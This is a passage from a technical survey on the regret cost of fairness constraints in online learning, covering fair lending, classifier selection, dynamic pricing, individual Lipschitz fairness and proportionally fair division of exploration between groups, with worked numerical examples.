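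(1 + p) √T,

apart from logarithms.

A constraint's ideal price is the reward per round that the agency would gain per unit of loosening. If loosening the constraint by 0.01 would gain 0.005, the price is 0.5. Chzhen and colleagues sketch an argument that the factor p is unavoidable in general. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limits despite chance, the agency must aim about 1/√T below them. This loses about p/√T of reward per round, or p√T over T rounds.

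With a tolerance of order 1/√T, the lender in Bechavod and colleagues' setting would have regret proportional to T. The agency avoids this because it may treat groups unevenly while it learns and make up for it later. It has to know the groups' relative sizes and each applicant's group, and rewards and spending must follow a model it can estimate, such as a linear one.

More groups make a small tolerance harder to meet. In the coin example, the typical imbalance is √((G − 1)/(2T)), so going from two equal groups to ten raises it from 0.07 to 0.21 percentage points. The tolerance required by the theorem rises much faster, roughly as G² for many groups, though there is no sign that an algorithm needs one this large. It rises this fast because the safety margin depends on the number of constraints and each group's allowance shrinks with its share of the population.

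### A penalty for unequal rates

Instead of setting a limit, the lender can subtract a penalty for unequal rates from the reward. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, apply this to choosing among N ready-made classifiers, which may also be language models or human experts. The learner picks one classifier per case and later sees the true answer. Each classifier has the utility

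accuracy − λ × parity gap − cost of use,

where the parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions and λ sets the weight of fairness. Suppose one classifier is 90% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points, and another is 85% accurate with a gap of 5. With λ = 0.3 the first is better, at 0.84 against 0.835. With λ = 0.4 the second is better, at 0.83 against 0.82. Regret compares the learner with the classifier that has the highest utility, however large its gap.

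The learner uses Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. For each classifier, it randomly draws an accuracy and a rate for each group from values that are plausible given the data so far. It then picks the classifier with the highest utility under these draws. Classifiers whose performance is still uncertain sometimes get high draws, so the learner keeps testing them.

If N is at least (ln T)^(5/2), the regret is at most of order

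(1 + λ/√π_min) × √(NT ln T),

where π_min is the rarest group's share of the cases. Without the penalty, the factor in brackets is 1. The growth in T stays the same, but a rare group makes the factor larger. After n trials of a classifier, only about n × π_min of them involve the rarest group, so the error in that group's rate is about 1/√(n π_min), and the penalty multiplies this error by λ.

The theorem covers only two groups, but the reasoning about estimation error carries over to more. Extrapolating to G equal groups, π_min is 1/G and λ/√π_min becomes λ√G. For λ = 1, the factor in brackets rises from 2.4 with two groups to 4.2 with ten. The size of the smallest group matters more than the number of groups. In one of the paper's datasets, the smallest of five racial and ethnic groups makes up 3.6% of the cases, which gives the same λ/√π_min as 28 equal groups.

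For a million rounds, the condition on N requires about 710 classifiers, while the experiments use between 10 and 56. With fewer classifiers than the condition requires, the bound has an additional term that grows as √T times a higher power of ln T. With 18 classifiers and a million rounds, this term is more than six times as large as the one for estimating the parity gap, ignoring constant factors. The two terms depend on π_min in almost the same way when λ/√π_min is large. Kher and colleagues do not give a lower bound showing that the extra logarithms are necessary, and the proof of their upper bound also requires two technical conditions on the best classifier.

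Late feedback on whether decisions were correct slows the learning of accuracy but not of the parity gap, which depends only on the decisions themselves. The choice of algorithm can make a large difference. UCB judges each classifier by the most optimistic estimate its data allow, so it treats the parity gap as zero until the margins of error for the two groups no longer overlap. On the dataset with five groups, with all the weight on fairness, the classifiers that UCB chose over 50,000 rounds had gaps averaging 15 percentage points above the smallest available, compared with 1.5 points for Thompson sampling.

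### When applicants do not arrive at random

The bounds so far assume that the population stays the same. If its composition can change, equal error rates may be impossible even for a learner that sees every outcome. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, give the learner a set of d prediction rules, called experts, each fair on every possible sequence. If arrivals were random, the task would be trivial because the learner could find the best expert and follow it.

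Suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and the learner can't use group membership. One expert refuses everybody. The other is wrong slightly more than 25% of the time, whatever the group and the true answer. In the first half of the run, half of A and nobody from B is creditworthy, so refusing everybody is wrong 25% of the time, slightly less often than the other expert. In the second half, everybody from B is creditworthy and refusing everybody is wrong 75% of the time, so the learner has to switch to the other expert.

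All of B's creditworthy applicants arrive after the switch, and the learner refuses about 25% of them. Half of A's arrive before the switch. The learner refuses nearly all of those and about 25% of the rest, so A's false negative rate is about 62.5%. The learner can't safely avoid this gap by using the second expert from the start, because its regret would grow in proportion to T if B's applicants stayed uncreditworthy to the end.

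Using a separate learner for each group would reverse the gap. A's learner would soon settle on the second expert and have a false negative rate of about 25%. B's learner would keep refusing everybody for about a third of the second half, which brings its false negative rate to about 50%. Blum and colleagues prove that no algorithm with vanishing regret can guarantee equal false negative rates, even if it uses group membership. In their construction for a minority of 20%, the false negative rate is about 99% for the minority and at most 62.5% for the majority. But the construction relies on an opponent who watches the learner and decides when creditworthy members of the minority appear, and it guarantees only about 20 of them in a million rounds.

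Separate learners do equalize the overall error rate, which counts both kinds of error. In the example, A's learner is wrong about 25% of the time throughout. B's learner is almost never wrong in the first half and wrong about 50% of the time in the second, so its average is also about 25%. Blum and colleagues prove this in general for multiplicative weights, which follows each expert with a probability that shrinks as that expert's errors add up. A learner using this method does about as well as the best expert, but not much better. Because each expert is equally accurate for every group, the learners' error rates end up nearly equal too.

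With a suitable learning rate, the regret bound is of order √(GT ln d), compared with √(T ln d) for a single learner. The same expert is best for all G learners, but each uses only its own group's data.

A more adaptive algorithm can make error rates unequal. Suppose that for group A, whichever expert the learner trusts more is always wrong, while for group B, one expert is right for a long time and then the other is. A learner that quickly follows the switch makes almost no errors on B but is wrong at least half the time on A, even though each expert is wrong half the time on both groups. B gets better decisions than any single expert could provide, so closing the gap would mean making B worse off.

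Decisions can also be discriminatory even when error rates are equal across groups. Blum and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups of college applicants, where half of each group is qualified. An admissions officer who admits everyone in one group and no one in the other makes the wrong decision for 50% of the applicants in each group.

### Goals that conflict even with full knowledge

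Some goals conflict even when the learner has nothing left to learn. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) uses David Blackwell's theory of repeated games to identify such conflicts. The learner tracks several averages at once, such as its regret and the difference between groups, and tries to bring them all into a target region. It can do so exactly when, for every fixed way outcomes might depend on the applicants, a learner who knew that dependence could reach the region on average. The theorem assumes the region is convex and the learner can estimate the population fast enough.

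In a hypothetical example, a lender must predict repayment equally accurately for groups A and B without seeing group membership. In group A, 80% of people have steady jobs, compared with 40% in group B. People with steady jobs always default, and 55% of the others do. The best prediction is default for everyone, which is right for 91% of A and 73% of B, a difference of 18 percentage points. The lender can't do better for B, so it can equalize accuracy only by predicting worse for A, which makes regret grow in proportion to T.

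In general, the difference in such examples is (1/2 − ε) times the total variation distance between the groups, where ε is the permitted difference in accuracy. The total variation distance, 0.4 here, is the largest difference between the groups in the share of members with any set of features. With an ε of 5 percentage points, the two goals are compatible in this construction only if the distance is at most about 0.11, so the groups must have nearly the same mix of features.

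A learner that sees group membership can easily achieve vanishing regret within each group by running a separate algorithm for each. If it can't see group membership, two people with the same features may need opposite decisions because they belong to different groups, and the learner can't tell them apart.

Forecasts can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration. Demographic parity means that the average forecast is the same for both groups. Calibration means that, for example, about 60% of the people given a 60% chance of repaying do repay. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B repay and the groups are equally large, a forecast of 60% for everyone meets both requirements, but it doesn't help the lender choose between applicants.

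The conflict returns if forecasts must be calibrated within each group. The forecast of 60% is 20 percentage points too low for A and 20 too high for B, for a total calibration error of 0.4. Forecasts of 80% for A and 40% for B would be calibrated but violate parity by 0.4. Chzhen and colleagues prove that if outcomes depend on group membership only through the features, the calibration error and the parity gap must in the worst case add up to at least the total variation distance. The learner can choose how to divide this minimum between the two, but more data will not reduce it.

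## What do fair pricing and similar treatment of similar people cost?

Some fairness rules limit how differently a learner may treat two groups or two people. A seller may have to keep two groups' prices close, or a lender may have to give nearly identical applicants nearly the same chance of a loan. The best policy under such a rule can depend on facts that the learner could otherwise ignore. Regret can then grow with a higher power of T than it would without the rule, even when measured against the fair benchmark.

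### Fair prices and fair sales

Suppose one customer from each of two groups arrives in every round, and the seller can offer them different prices for the same product. At price p, the customer from group 1 buys with probability 0.6 − 0.1p and the one from group 2 with probability 0.8 − 0.1p. The seller earns most by charging 3 in group 1 and 4 in group 2, for an average revenue of 2.50 per round.

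*Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, by Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, defines fairness for sellers who already know the demand. Price fairness limits the difference between the two groups' prices, and demand fairness limits the difference between their purchase rates. Each limit is a fraction, λ, of the difference that would arise without a fairness rule. With λ = 1/2, the prices in the example may differ by at most 0.5, and with λ = 0 they must be equal.

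The table gives the most profitable prices under some of these rules. Buyers' surplus is what the product is worth to the buyers minus what they pay.

| Rule | Price, group 1 | Price, group 2 | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.500 | 1.250 |
| Half the price difference | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.488 | 1.281 |
| Equal prices | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.450 | 1.325 |
| Equal purchase rates | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.450 | 1.225 |

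Equalizing purchase rates doubles the price difference, so fairness in purchase rates conflicts with fairness in prices here. Cohen and colleagues prove that a seller can't satisfy both, even in simple settings.

In this example, the population-level cost of price fairness is 0.05 × (1 − λ)² per round, so halving the price difference reduces revenue by only 0.5%. Regret counts the seller's loss but not the buyers' gain. Equal prices lower revenue by 0.05 and raise buyers' surplus by 0.075. Cohen and colleagues show that, for linear demand, a little price fairness raises the sum of profit and buyers' surplus, too much can lower it, and demand fairness always lowers it.

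### A limit the seller has to discover

A seller who doesn't know the demand doesn't know this limit either, because it depends on the prices that would be best without the rule. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for price fairness. It assumes that demand falls smoothly as the price rises, but not that it follows a known formula. The prices must, with high probability, stay within the limit in every round. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret against the fair benchmark then grows as T^(4/5), compared with √T for ordinary pricing. Over a million rounds, that is about 63,000 compared with 1,000.

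This is because revenue hardly changes near the best price. In the example, a price off by e loses only 0.1 × e² per round. Detecting a revenue difference of order e² among random purchases takes order 1/e⁴ rounds, so after n rounds the seller knows the best price only to within about 1/n^(1/4). Without a fairness rule this is accurate enough, because an error of 1/T^(1/4) loses about 1/√T per round, or √T over T rounds.

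The same error loses more under the rule. A seller who underestimates the difference between the unconstrained prices by e has to keep the two prices closer together than necessary. With λ = 1/2, this loses about 0.025 × e per round, which is proportional to e rather than e². An error of 0.01 loses 0.00025, which is 25 times what the same error in one group's price would lose without the rule. Overestimating the difference would break the rule. If the seller spends n rounds measuring the difference and loses a constant amount in each, the total loss is of order n + T/n^(1/4). The two terms are equal when n is T^(4/5).

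The algorithm of Chen and colleagues has three stages:

1. It searches for each group's best unconstrained price. It tests the two prices that divide the current range into thirds and drops the outer third next to the less profitable one. Both groups get the same price during these tests, so the rule holds. The search takes order T^(4/5) rounds and ends with a range about 1/T^(1/5) wide.
2. It works out the permitted difference from a deliberately low estimate. It then tests about T^(1/5) pairs of prices, with this difference between them, for order T^(3/5) rounds in total.
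3. It offers the best pair until the end.

The second stage needs to test only pairs with the full permitted difference because the best fair prices always use all of it.

The algorithm's constants are so large that, for the demand curves in the example and a horizon of a million rounds, it would need to test each price for more than 13 billion rounds and would never finish the first stage. The paper's simulations presumably used shorter tests, and their regret grew at about the 4/5 rate or slightly more slowly between 100,000 and a million rounds.

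### Two demand curves that look the same

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on T^(4/5) regret by more than logarithmic factors when λ is well away from 0 and 1. In the hard problem they use, prices lie between 1 and 2, and the best price for group 2 is 2. Group 1 has one of two demand curves with slightly different best prices, for example 1 and 1.0025. The curves are identical at prices above 1.0175, and at lower prices their purchase probabilities differ by about one in a million.

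With λ = 1/2, the best fair prices are about 1.25 and 1.75. Both curves give the same sales at those prices, so the seller can't use fair and profitable prices to learn which curve is right. To find out, it has to offer group 1 a price below 1.0175. The fairness rule then keeps group 2's price below about 1.52, and the seller loses a substantial amount in each such round.

If the two possible best prices differ by s, the purchase probabilities differ by order s², so the seller needs order 1/s⁴ of these unprofitable rounds to tell the curves apart. A seller who never finds out has to assume the smaller limit, which loses order s per round, or order sT in total, if the larger one is correct. The two losses are equal when s is about 1/T^(1/5), and each is then of order T^(4/5).

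### Limits the seller knows

The high regret rate depends on the limit being relative. If a regulator instead fixes the permitted difference at, for example, 0.5, the seller only has to find the best pair of prices within that limit. Chen and colleagues show that a simple use of UCB then has regret of order T^(2/3), and they think a better algorithm could reach √T. The limit is also known when λ = 0, because both groups must get the same price, and regret of order √T is possible.

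*Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Miao and Wang, 2025) proves near-optimal regret for both price fairness and demand fairness. Its price fairness applies between groups and over time, so each group's prices must also stay fairly stable. The algorithm for price fairness is a version of UCB that rarely changes its prices. According to Chen and colleagues, its regret is of order √T when the fairness limit is fixed and demand follows a known type of formula. Under demand fairness, a shop might charge students less so that they buy about as often as other customers.

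A known formula might also help with a relative limit, because the seller could then use sales at any price to help estimate the unconstrained best prices. Chen and colleagues leave open how much this would reduce regret.

### Equal prices on average

A seller can also treat groups equally on average while charging individual customers different prices. *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Xu, Qiao and Wang, 2022) requires both the average price offered and the average price paid to be the same for two groups. The second requirement is necessary because groups offered the same average price can still pay different average prices if one group turns down high prices more often.

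In their example, 30% of customers belong to group 1 and 70% to group 2, and they accept three possible prices at these rates:

| Group | $0.625 | $0.70 | $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Without fairness requirements, the seller would charge $1 in group 1 and $0.70 in group 2 and earn $0.542 per customer. With fixed prices, the seller can meet both requirements only by charging everyone the same price, which earns at most $0.50 per customer.

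The seller can earn more by offering random discounts. It can offer group 1 a price of $0.625 with probability 20/29 and group 2 a price of $0.70 with probability 25/29, and charge $1 otherwise. The average offer is then about $0.741 in both groups, and buyers in both pay about $0.727 on average. Revenue is $0.510 per customer, so the population-level cost falls from 7.7% to 5.8%.

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues considers only policies with equal average offers. It repeatedly tests a few of them, chosen to provide data on each price that a good policy might need. After each stage, it drops the policies that appear to earn too little or to lead to unequal payments. With m possible prices, the regret and the differences in average payments, each added up over all rounds, are of order m^(3/2) √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm may be impractical to run because the set of random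 policies is infinite and the payment rule makes the optimisation hard.

Xu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with equal average offers and regret of order √T must accumulate payment differences of order √T on some problem. In the example, a seller could avoid all unfairness by always charging both groups $1, but would earn about $10,300 less over a million customers than with the best random policy.

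Regret grows as √T here and as T^(4/5) under the relative limit largely because the assumptions about prices differ. Xu and colleagues fix a short list of prices in advance and assume that each one sells with at least some minimum probability. In the hard problem of Chen and colleagues, the best prices move closer together as the horizon grows, which a fixed list rules out. The fairness rules also differ. Average offers and payments depend only on prices that the seller actually charges, while the relative limit depends on prices that a fair seller would otherwise have no reason to charge. Tolerating some unfairness during learning does not by itself lower the rate, since Chen and colleagues prove the same T^(4/5) when violations only add a penalty to regret.

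### Similar prices for similar customers

Many sellers set prices using a customer's individual features rather than a group label. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) requires similar prices for customers who value the product similarly. In the paper's model, the probability of a purchase depends on u − αp, where p is the price, α is the sensitivity to price and u is a weighted sum of the customer's features. The prices for two customers may differ by at most δ times the difference in their u.

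Suppose a customer offered price p buys with probability u − p, and u is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best unconstrained price is u/2. If δ is 1/4, the fair price rises half as fast with u as the unconstrained price does, and the seller loses 0.9% of revenue. Charging everyone the same price would lose 3.6%.

The regret from learning is of order T^(2/3), the same power of T as for biased scores, even though the seller only has to learn α and a few weights. The upper and lower bounds match. When δ is fairly small, the best fair price is a linear function of the features. A seller who charges these prices can't separate the effect of the price on sales from the effect of the features, because the price always changes with the features.

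The seller can separate them by shifting everyone's price up and down a little, which preserves the differences between customers. Roughly, if these shifts lose S in revenue overall, they reduce the error in the weights to about 1/√S. The best fair policy uses the full permitted difference, so the revenue lost to an error in the weights is proportional to the error, about T/√S in total. The two losses are equal when S is about T^(2/3), which gives the rate. Without the rule, the loss from errors would grow with the square of the error, to about T/S in total, and the two losses would be equal when S is about √T.

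### Similar chances for similar people

Xue and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions between two options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Each applicant has d features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any two applicants with features x and x′, the chances of approval must satisfy

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and Dwork and colleagues proposed it as a definition of fairness in 2012. A smaller L makes the rule stricter. With L = 2, the chances of two applicants who are 0.05 apart can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

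An unconstrained lender approves everyone on one side of a boundary and refuses everyone on the other. If similar people must be treated similarly, the chance of approval has to rise gradually, so the lender must decide at random for some people near the boundary. Xue and colleagues prove that the best fair policy differs from the unconstrained one only within 1/L of the boundary.

In the simplest example, applicants have one feature, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Approving an applicant earns x − 1/2 more than refusing, so the unconstrained lender approves everyone above 1/2. For L of at least 1, a best fair policy approves with probability 1/2 + L(x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1. Its population-level cost is 1/(24L²) per round, compared with 1/8 − L/12 when L is below 1.

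| L | Applicants with a random decision | Cost per round | Cost over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.0833 | 83,333 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0417 | 41,667 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0104 | 10,417 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.0017 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0004 | 417 |

Doubling L halves the number of people in the zone. It also halves the average loss from a wrong decision there, because the two options are closer in value near the boundary. The total loss therefore falls to a quarter. Xue and colleagues prove that this loss is of order 1/L² for any number of features, once L is large enough.

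### Learning what to do on the boundary

The lender earns the same whether it approves or rejects an applicant exactly on the boundary, but that applicant's chance of approval restricts the chances of everyone nearby. If more good than bad applicants lie close to that point, the lender should set a high chance there, and otherwise a low one. The best chance can vary along the boundary, so the lender has to learn a function for it as well as where the boundary lies.

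This function has d − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the features. The chances the lender sets on the boundary determine the rest of the policy, because the chance should rise as fast as the rule allows on the good side and fall as fast as it allows on the bad side.

The main algorithm starts by approving everyone with probability 1/2 for on the order of √T rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. It then updates its policy each time the number of rounds has doubled. At each update, it estimates the rewards of both options, calculates the best approval probabilities the fairness rule allows for the applicants seen so far, and extends them to everyone else without breaking the rule. When the features vary continuously, it needs no further deliberate exploration, because the random decisions near the boundary keep producing data on both options. A second algorithm, based on UCB, handles discrete features.

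Both algorithms obey the rule in every round. Their regret against the fair benchmark is of order √T for up to three features, apart from logarithms. For d of at least 4 it is of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)).

The first term is the ordinary regret from learning linear rewards. The second comes from the boundary function, which the lender can learn from n applicants only to within about 1/n^(1/(d−1)). Summing this error over T rounds gives the stated power of T.

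The table shows the larger term for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Features | Power of T | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 31,623 |
| 10 | 8/9 | 215,443 |

With five features, the rule raises regret from about 1,000 to about 31,600, even though regret is measured against a policy that obeys the same rule.

Xue and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for L between 0 and 1, with distance defined as the sum of the differences in the features. In their hard problem, the lender can know the rewards exactly but doesn't know the distribution of applicants. They divide the boundary into about T small patches. In each patch, slightly more applicants lie on one side of the boundary than on the other, and the lender has to find out which side has more. With five features and a million rounds, there are about 32 patches along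 each of the boundary's four dimensions, which makes roughly a million patches. The lender sees on the order of one applicant per patch, too few to tell which side has more.

Many problems are easier than this. In most of the paper's simulations with four features, the best chance was 1/2 everywhere on the boundary, and regret grew at close to √T. When the best chance varied along the boundary, regret grew roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

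The population-level loss adds to these losses from learning. In the one-feature example with L = 0.5, the population-level loss is about 83,000 over a million rounds, while the loss from learning is of order 1,000.

The rule protects individuals rather than groups, so the number of groups doesn't appear in the bounds. Suppose everyone in group A has a feature above 0.6 and everyone in group B has one below 0.4. With L = 5, the lender may approve all of A and refuse all of B, because any two applicants from different groups are more than 0.2 apart.

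## What does it cost to share the burden of exploration between groups?

When a learner serves several groups, it can choose which group bears most of the burden of trying inferior arms. The policy with the lowest total regret puts this burden on the group whose best arm has the lowest expected reward. A fairer division raises total regret, but only by an amount that grows as ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Once the learner knows the arms, it gives every group its best one, so this kind of fairness adds no regret at the population level.

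### Two groups that share a drug

Baek and Farias model the problem as a grouped bandit. In each round, a member of a randomly drawn group arrives, and the learner picks one of the arms available to that group. Some arms are available to several groups and have the same mean reward for each, so trying a shared arm on one group also informs decisions for the others.

Their simplest example has two groups and three arms. Suppose a clinic treats equal numbers of patients from groups A and B. Drug 1 is available to both groups, drug 2 only to A and drug 3 only to B. The drugs' average benefits are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Drug 1 is worse than the alternative for both groups, but the clinic has to try it to learn this.

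For rewards of this kind, the Lai–Robbins bound implies that a learner must try an inferior arm with gap Δ about 2 ln T / Δ² times. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the total is about 2 ln T / Δ. If the groups learned separately over a million rounds, A would need about 111 trials of drug 1, for a regret of 55, while B would need 56 trials, for a regret of 39. B needs fewer because drug 1 is further below its best drug. A group's gain from pooling the data is its regret when learning separately minus its regret under the joint policy. These figures, like the theory behind them, include only the part of regret that grows as ln T.

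### Why the lowest total regret leaves one group with nothing

If the clinic pools its data, 111 trials of drug 1 are enough for both groups. Each trial adds 0.5 to regret if the patient is from A and 0.7 if the patient is from B, so total regret is lowest when all the trials are on patients from A. A's regret is then 55, the same as it would be alone, and B's is almost zero.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens in general. Every policy with the lowest possible total regret gives no gain to the group whose best arm has the lowest mean, provided that only one group is in that position. The proof has four steps:

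1. Take an arm that is inferior for every group that can use it. Among these groups, the one with the lowest best reward has the smallest gap to the arm, so it needs the most trials to rule the arm out. Its Lai–Robbins bound sets the minimum number of trials in total.
2. The same group also loses the least on each trial. Total regret is therefore lowest when that group makes all the trials, which gives a lower bound for every policy.
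3. A refined version of UCB, called KL-UCB, reaches this lower bound. A policy can therefore be regret-optimal only if it divides the trials in the same way, apart from amounts that are negligible next to ln T.
4. Now take the group with the lowest best reward of all. Its inferior arms are inferior for everyone else too, because every other group has something better. This group therefore makes all the trials of its inferior arms, as many as it would make alone, and gains nothing.

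UCB divides the trials unevenly even though it ignores groups. In the clinic, a patient from A gets drug 1 only when the drug's score exceeds 0.5, and a patient from B only when it exceeds about 0.7. The score rises slowly between trials because its margin of error grows with ln t. Soon after the score passes 0.5, a patient from A gets the drug and the new result narrows the margin again, so the score almost never reaches 0.7.

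Some problems involve no such conflict. If drug 1 had an average benefit of 0.6, it would be the best drug for A. A's patients would take it all the time, and B would learn about it from them without adding to anyone's regret. A could not gain from B, because B's patients can't take drug 2. The conference version by Baek and Farias shows that all groups can gain at once only if each has an inferior arm that it shares with another group.

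### A fair division of the gain

Baek and Farias define a fair division using John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which several parties can gain by cooperating but gain nothing if they fail to agree. Nash required that the division waste nothing and treat identical parties identically. It must also not depend on the units in which each party measures its gain, and it must not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Only the division with the largest product of gains meets these conditions. The policies with the lowest total regret leave some group with no gain, so their product is zero, the lowest possible value.

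In the clinic example, let q be the share of drug 1's trials done on B's patients. These trials replace trials on A's patients, so A gains 55.3 × q. B would lose 77.4 if all the trials were done on its patients, so its gain is 39.5 − 77.4 × q. The product of the two gains is zero at q = 0 and q = 0.51, and it is largest halfway between, at about 0.255.

The table gives the regret over a million rounds and the price of fairness, as a share of the largest possible total gain. Max-min fairness equalizes the two gains here.

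| Division | Regret of A | Regret of B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 55.3 | 39.5 | 94.7 | – |
| Lowest total regret | 55.3 | 0 | 55.3 | 0% |
| Nash solution | 41.2 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 14% |
| Max-min fairness | 38.8 | 23.0 | 61.8 | 17% |

The Nash solution gives up one seventh of the gain and raises total regret by about 10%, or less than 6 over a million rounds.

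In examples with this structure, the price depends only on the ratio of the two gaps to the shared arm. For the Nash solution it is

½ × (1 − Δ_A / Δ_B),

which always stays below one half. For max-min fairness it is (Δ_B − Δ_A) / (Δ_B + Δ_A), which can come close to 100%. If A's gap is a tenth of B's, the Nash solution gives up 45% of the gain and max-min fairness 82%. B's patients then lose ten times as much on each trial as A's, and max-min fairness still requires them to take over enough trials to make the gains equal.

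### How PF-UCB divides the trials

The clinic doesn't know the gaps at the start, so it can't calculate the fair shares in advance. Baek and Farias propose an algorithm called PF-UCB (proportionally fair UCB), which estimates them as it learns. In each round it does the following:

1. From the average rewards so far, it estimates how many trials each inferior arm needs and how much each group loses per trial. It calculates the division of these trials that would maximise the product of the gains.
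2. It finds the arm with the highest UCB score for each group and puts these arms on a list.
3. If the list contains an arm that is available to the arriving person's group, and the group has not yet exceeded its share of that arm's trials, it picks this arm.
4. Otherwise it picks the available arm with the highest average reward.

In the clinic, drug 1 goes on the list when it has the highest score for group A. A patient from group B may then get it even though drug 3 has a higher score for B. Once B's patients account for more than about a quarter of the drug's trials, only A's patients get it until the shares are back in balance.

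Baek and Farias prove that, in the long run, no policy achieves a larger product of gains than PF-UCB. They also simulated the example with means of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 for 3,000 rounds, averaging over 500 runs. Under KL-UCB, B's regret hardly grew after about 200 rounds. Under PF-UCB, both groups' regrets kept growing, and A's was lower than under KL-UCB. Total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB, and the price of fairness was 6.5%. Both figures are about half of what the theory predicts for very long horizons, probably because the theory leaves out regret from the early rounds, which still matters after 3,000 rounds.

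### How the price grows with the number of groups

For G groups, Baek and Farias prove that

price of fairness ≤ 1 − r × (2√G − 1) / G.

The factor r measures how unequal the groups' opportunities are. A group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving another group worse off than if that other group learned alone. The factor r is the smallest of these maximum gains divided by the largest. In the clinic, A could gain at most 28 and B at most 39, so r is about 0.71. The bound on the price of fairness is then 35%, and the actual price is 14%.

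The proof applies a general result from *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, about dividing resources with full knowledge. The paper also gives a bound of 1 − 4G/(G + 1)² for max-min fairness when all parties have equal opportunities. The table compares the two bounds for r = 1.

| Groups | Nash solution | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 25 | 64% | 85% |
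| 100 | 81% | 96% |

An example with 100 parties shows where the 81% comes from. Suppose one plan gives ten parties a gain of 1 each, and each of ninety other plans gives a gain of 1 to a different one of the remaining parties. The planner can mix the plans. Using only the first plan produces the largest total, 10. The Nash solution gives the first plan a weight of 10% and each of the others 1%, so ten parties gain 0.1 each and ninety gain 0.01 each. The total is 1.9, which is 81% below 10. Max-min fairness would give every party 1/91, for a total of about 1.1.

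According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the bound for the Nash solution is exact for general division problems when the number of parties is a perfect square. In bandits the bound may be too high, because exploration creates only certain kinds of conflict. If every arm is available either to all groups or to just one, the price is at most one half for any number of groups. The regret-optimal policy then assigns all the shared exploration to the group with the lowest best reward. The Nash solution moves some of that burden to the other groups, and Baek and Farias show that each of them still keeps at least half of its gain.

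They also calculated the price for two families of random problems, with 500 problems for each number of groups. In the first family there are ten arms, and each arm is available to each group with probability one half. The second family has one large group that can use every arm. Each of the other groups can use one bad arm, shared only with the large group, and one good arm that is available to everyone. The large group also has an even better arm of its own. The table gives the median prices.

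| Groups | Random access | One large group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 45.4% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 52.1% |

When each group has access to a random set of arms, adding groups makes it more likely that an arm is the best one available to some group, which then tests it without adding regret. The fourth-best arm has a 1 in 16 chance of being the best available to any given group, so it is the best for at least one group about 18% of the time with three groups and 96% of the time with fifty. This leaves fewer regret-adding trials to divide among the groups, which probably explains why the price of fairness falls as groups are added.

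In the family with one large group, the regret-optimal policy lets each small group test its own bad arm, and the large group gets the whole gain. The Nash solution leaves the large group with only 1/G of this gain and transfers the rest by making it take over some of the trials. Each trial loses more in the large group than it saves in a small one. The price is therefore

(1 − 1/G) × (1 − Δ_small / Δ_large),

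where the two gaps are those between the bad arm and the best arm of a small group and of the large one. The formula holds unless the large group would have to take over all the trials. In these random problems the typical ratio of the gaps is one half, so the formula gives 33%, 40%, 45% and 49%, close to the medians in the table.

The price of fairness therefore levels off as groups are added, at a value that depends on the gaps. With fifty groups and a gap ratio of one half, the Nash solution gives up 49% of the gain and raises total regret by about 26%. In a case study of warfarin dosing, Baek and Farias found that fairness between racial groups reduced the gain by less than 1%.

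### When one group's presence harms another

The bound assumes that no group loses by pooling its data under the regret-optimal policy. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, show that this assumption can fail over a limited horizon. In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges whose mean rewards differ by 1/√T. The majority, 95% of all drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. Only the drivers who can reach both, one in 400 overall, can have any regret.

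Because the difference is so small, the UCB scores depend mainly on the margins of error, and the algorithm sends drivers who can use either bridge across the one that has had less traffic. That is the bottom bridge when the majority is present and the top bridge when the service has only minority drivers. When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret is therefore of order √T with the majority present and at most a constant without it. When the bottom bridge is better, the result is reversed and the majority's presence helps.

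Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this entirely. If the two bridges are equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T, because T rounds don't provide enough evidence to tell the bridges apart. So no algorithm can always match the better of UCB's results with and without the majority. The regret is small, however, since in a million rounds about 2,500 drivers have a choice and each can lose at most 0.001, for a total of at most 2.5.

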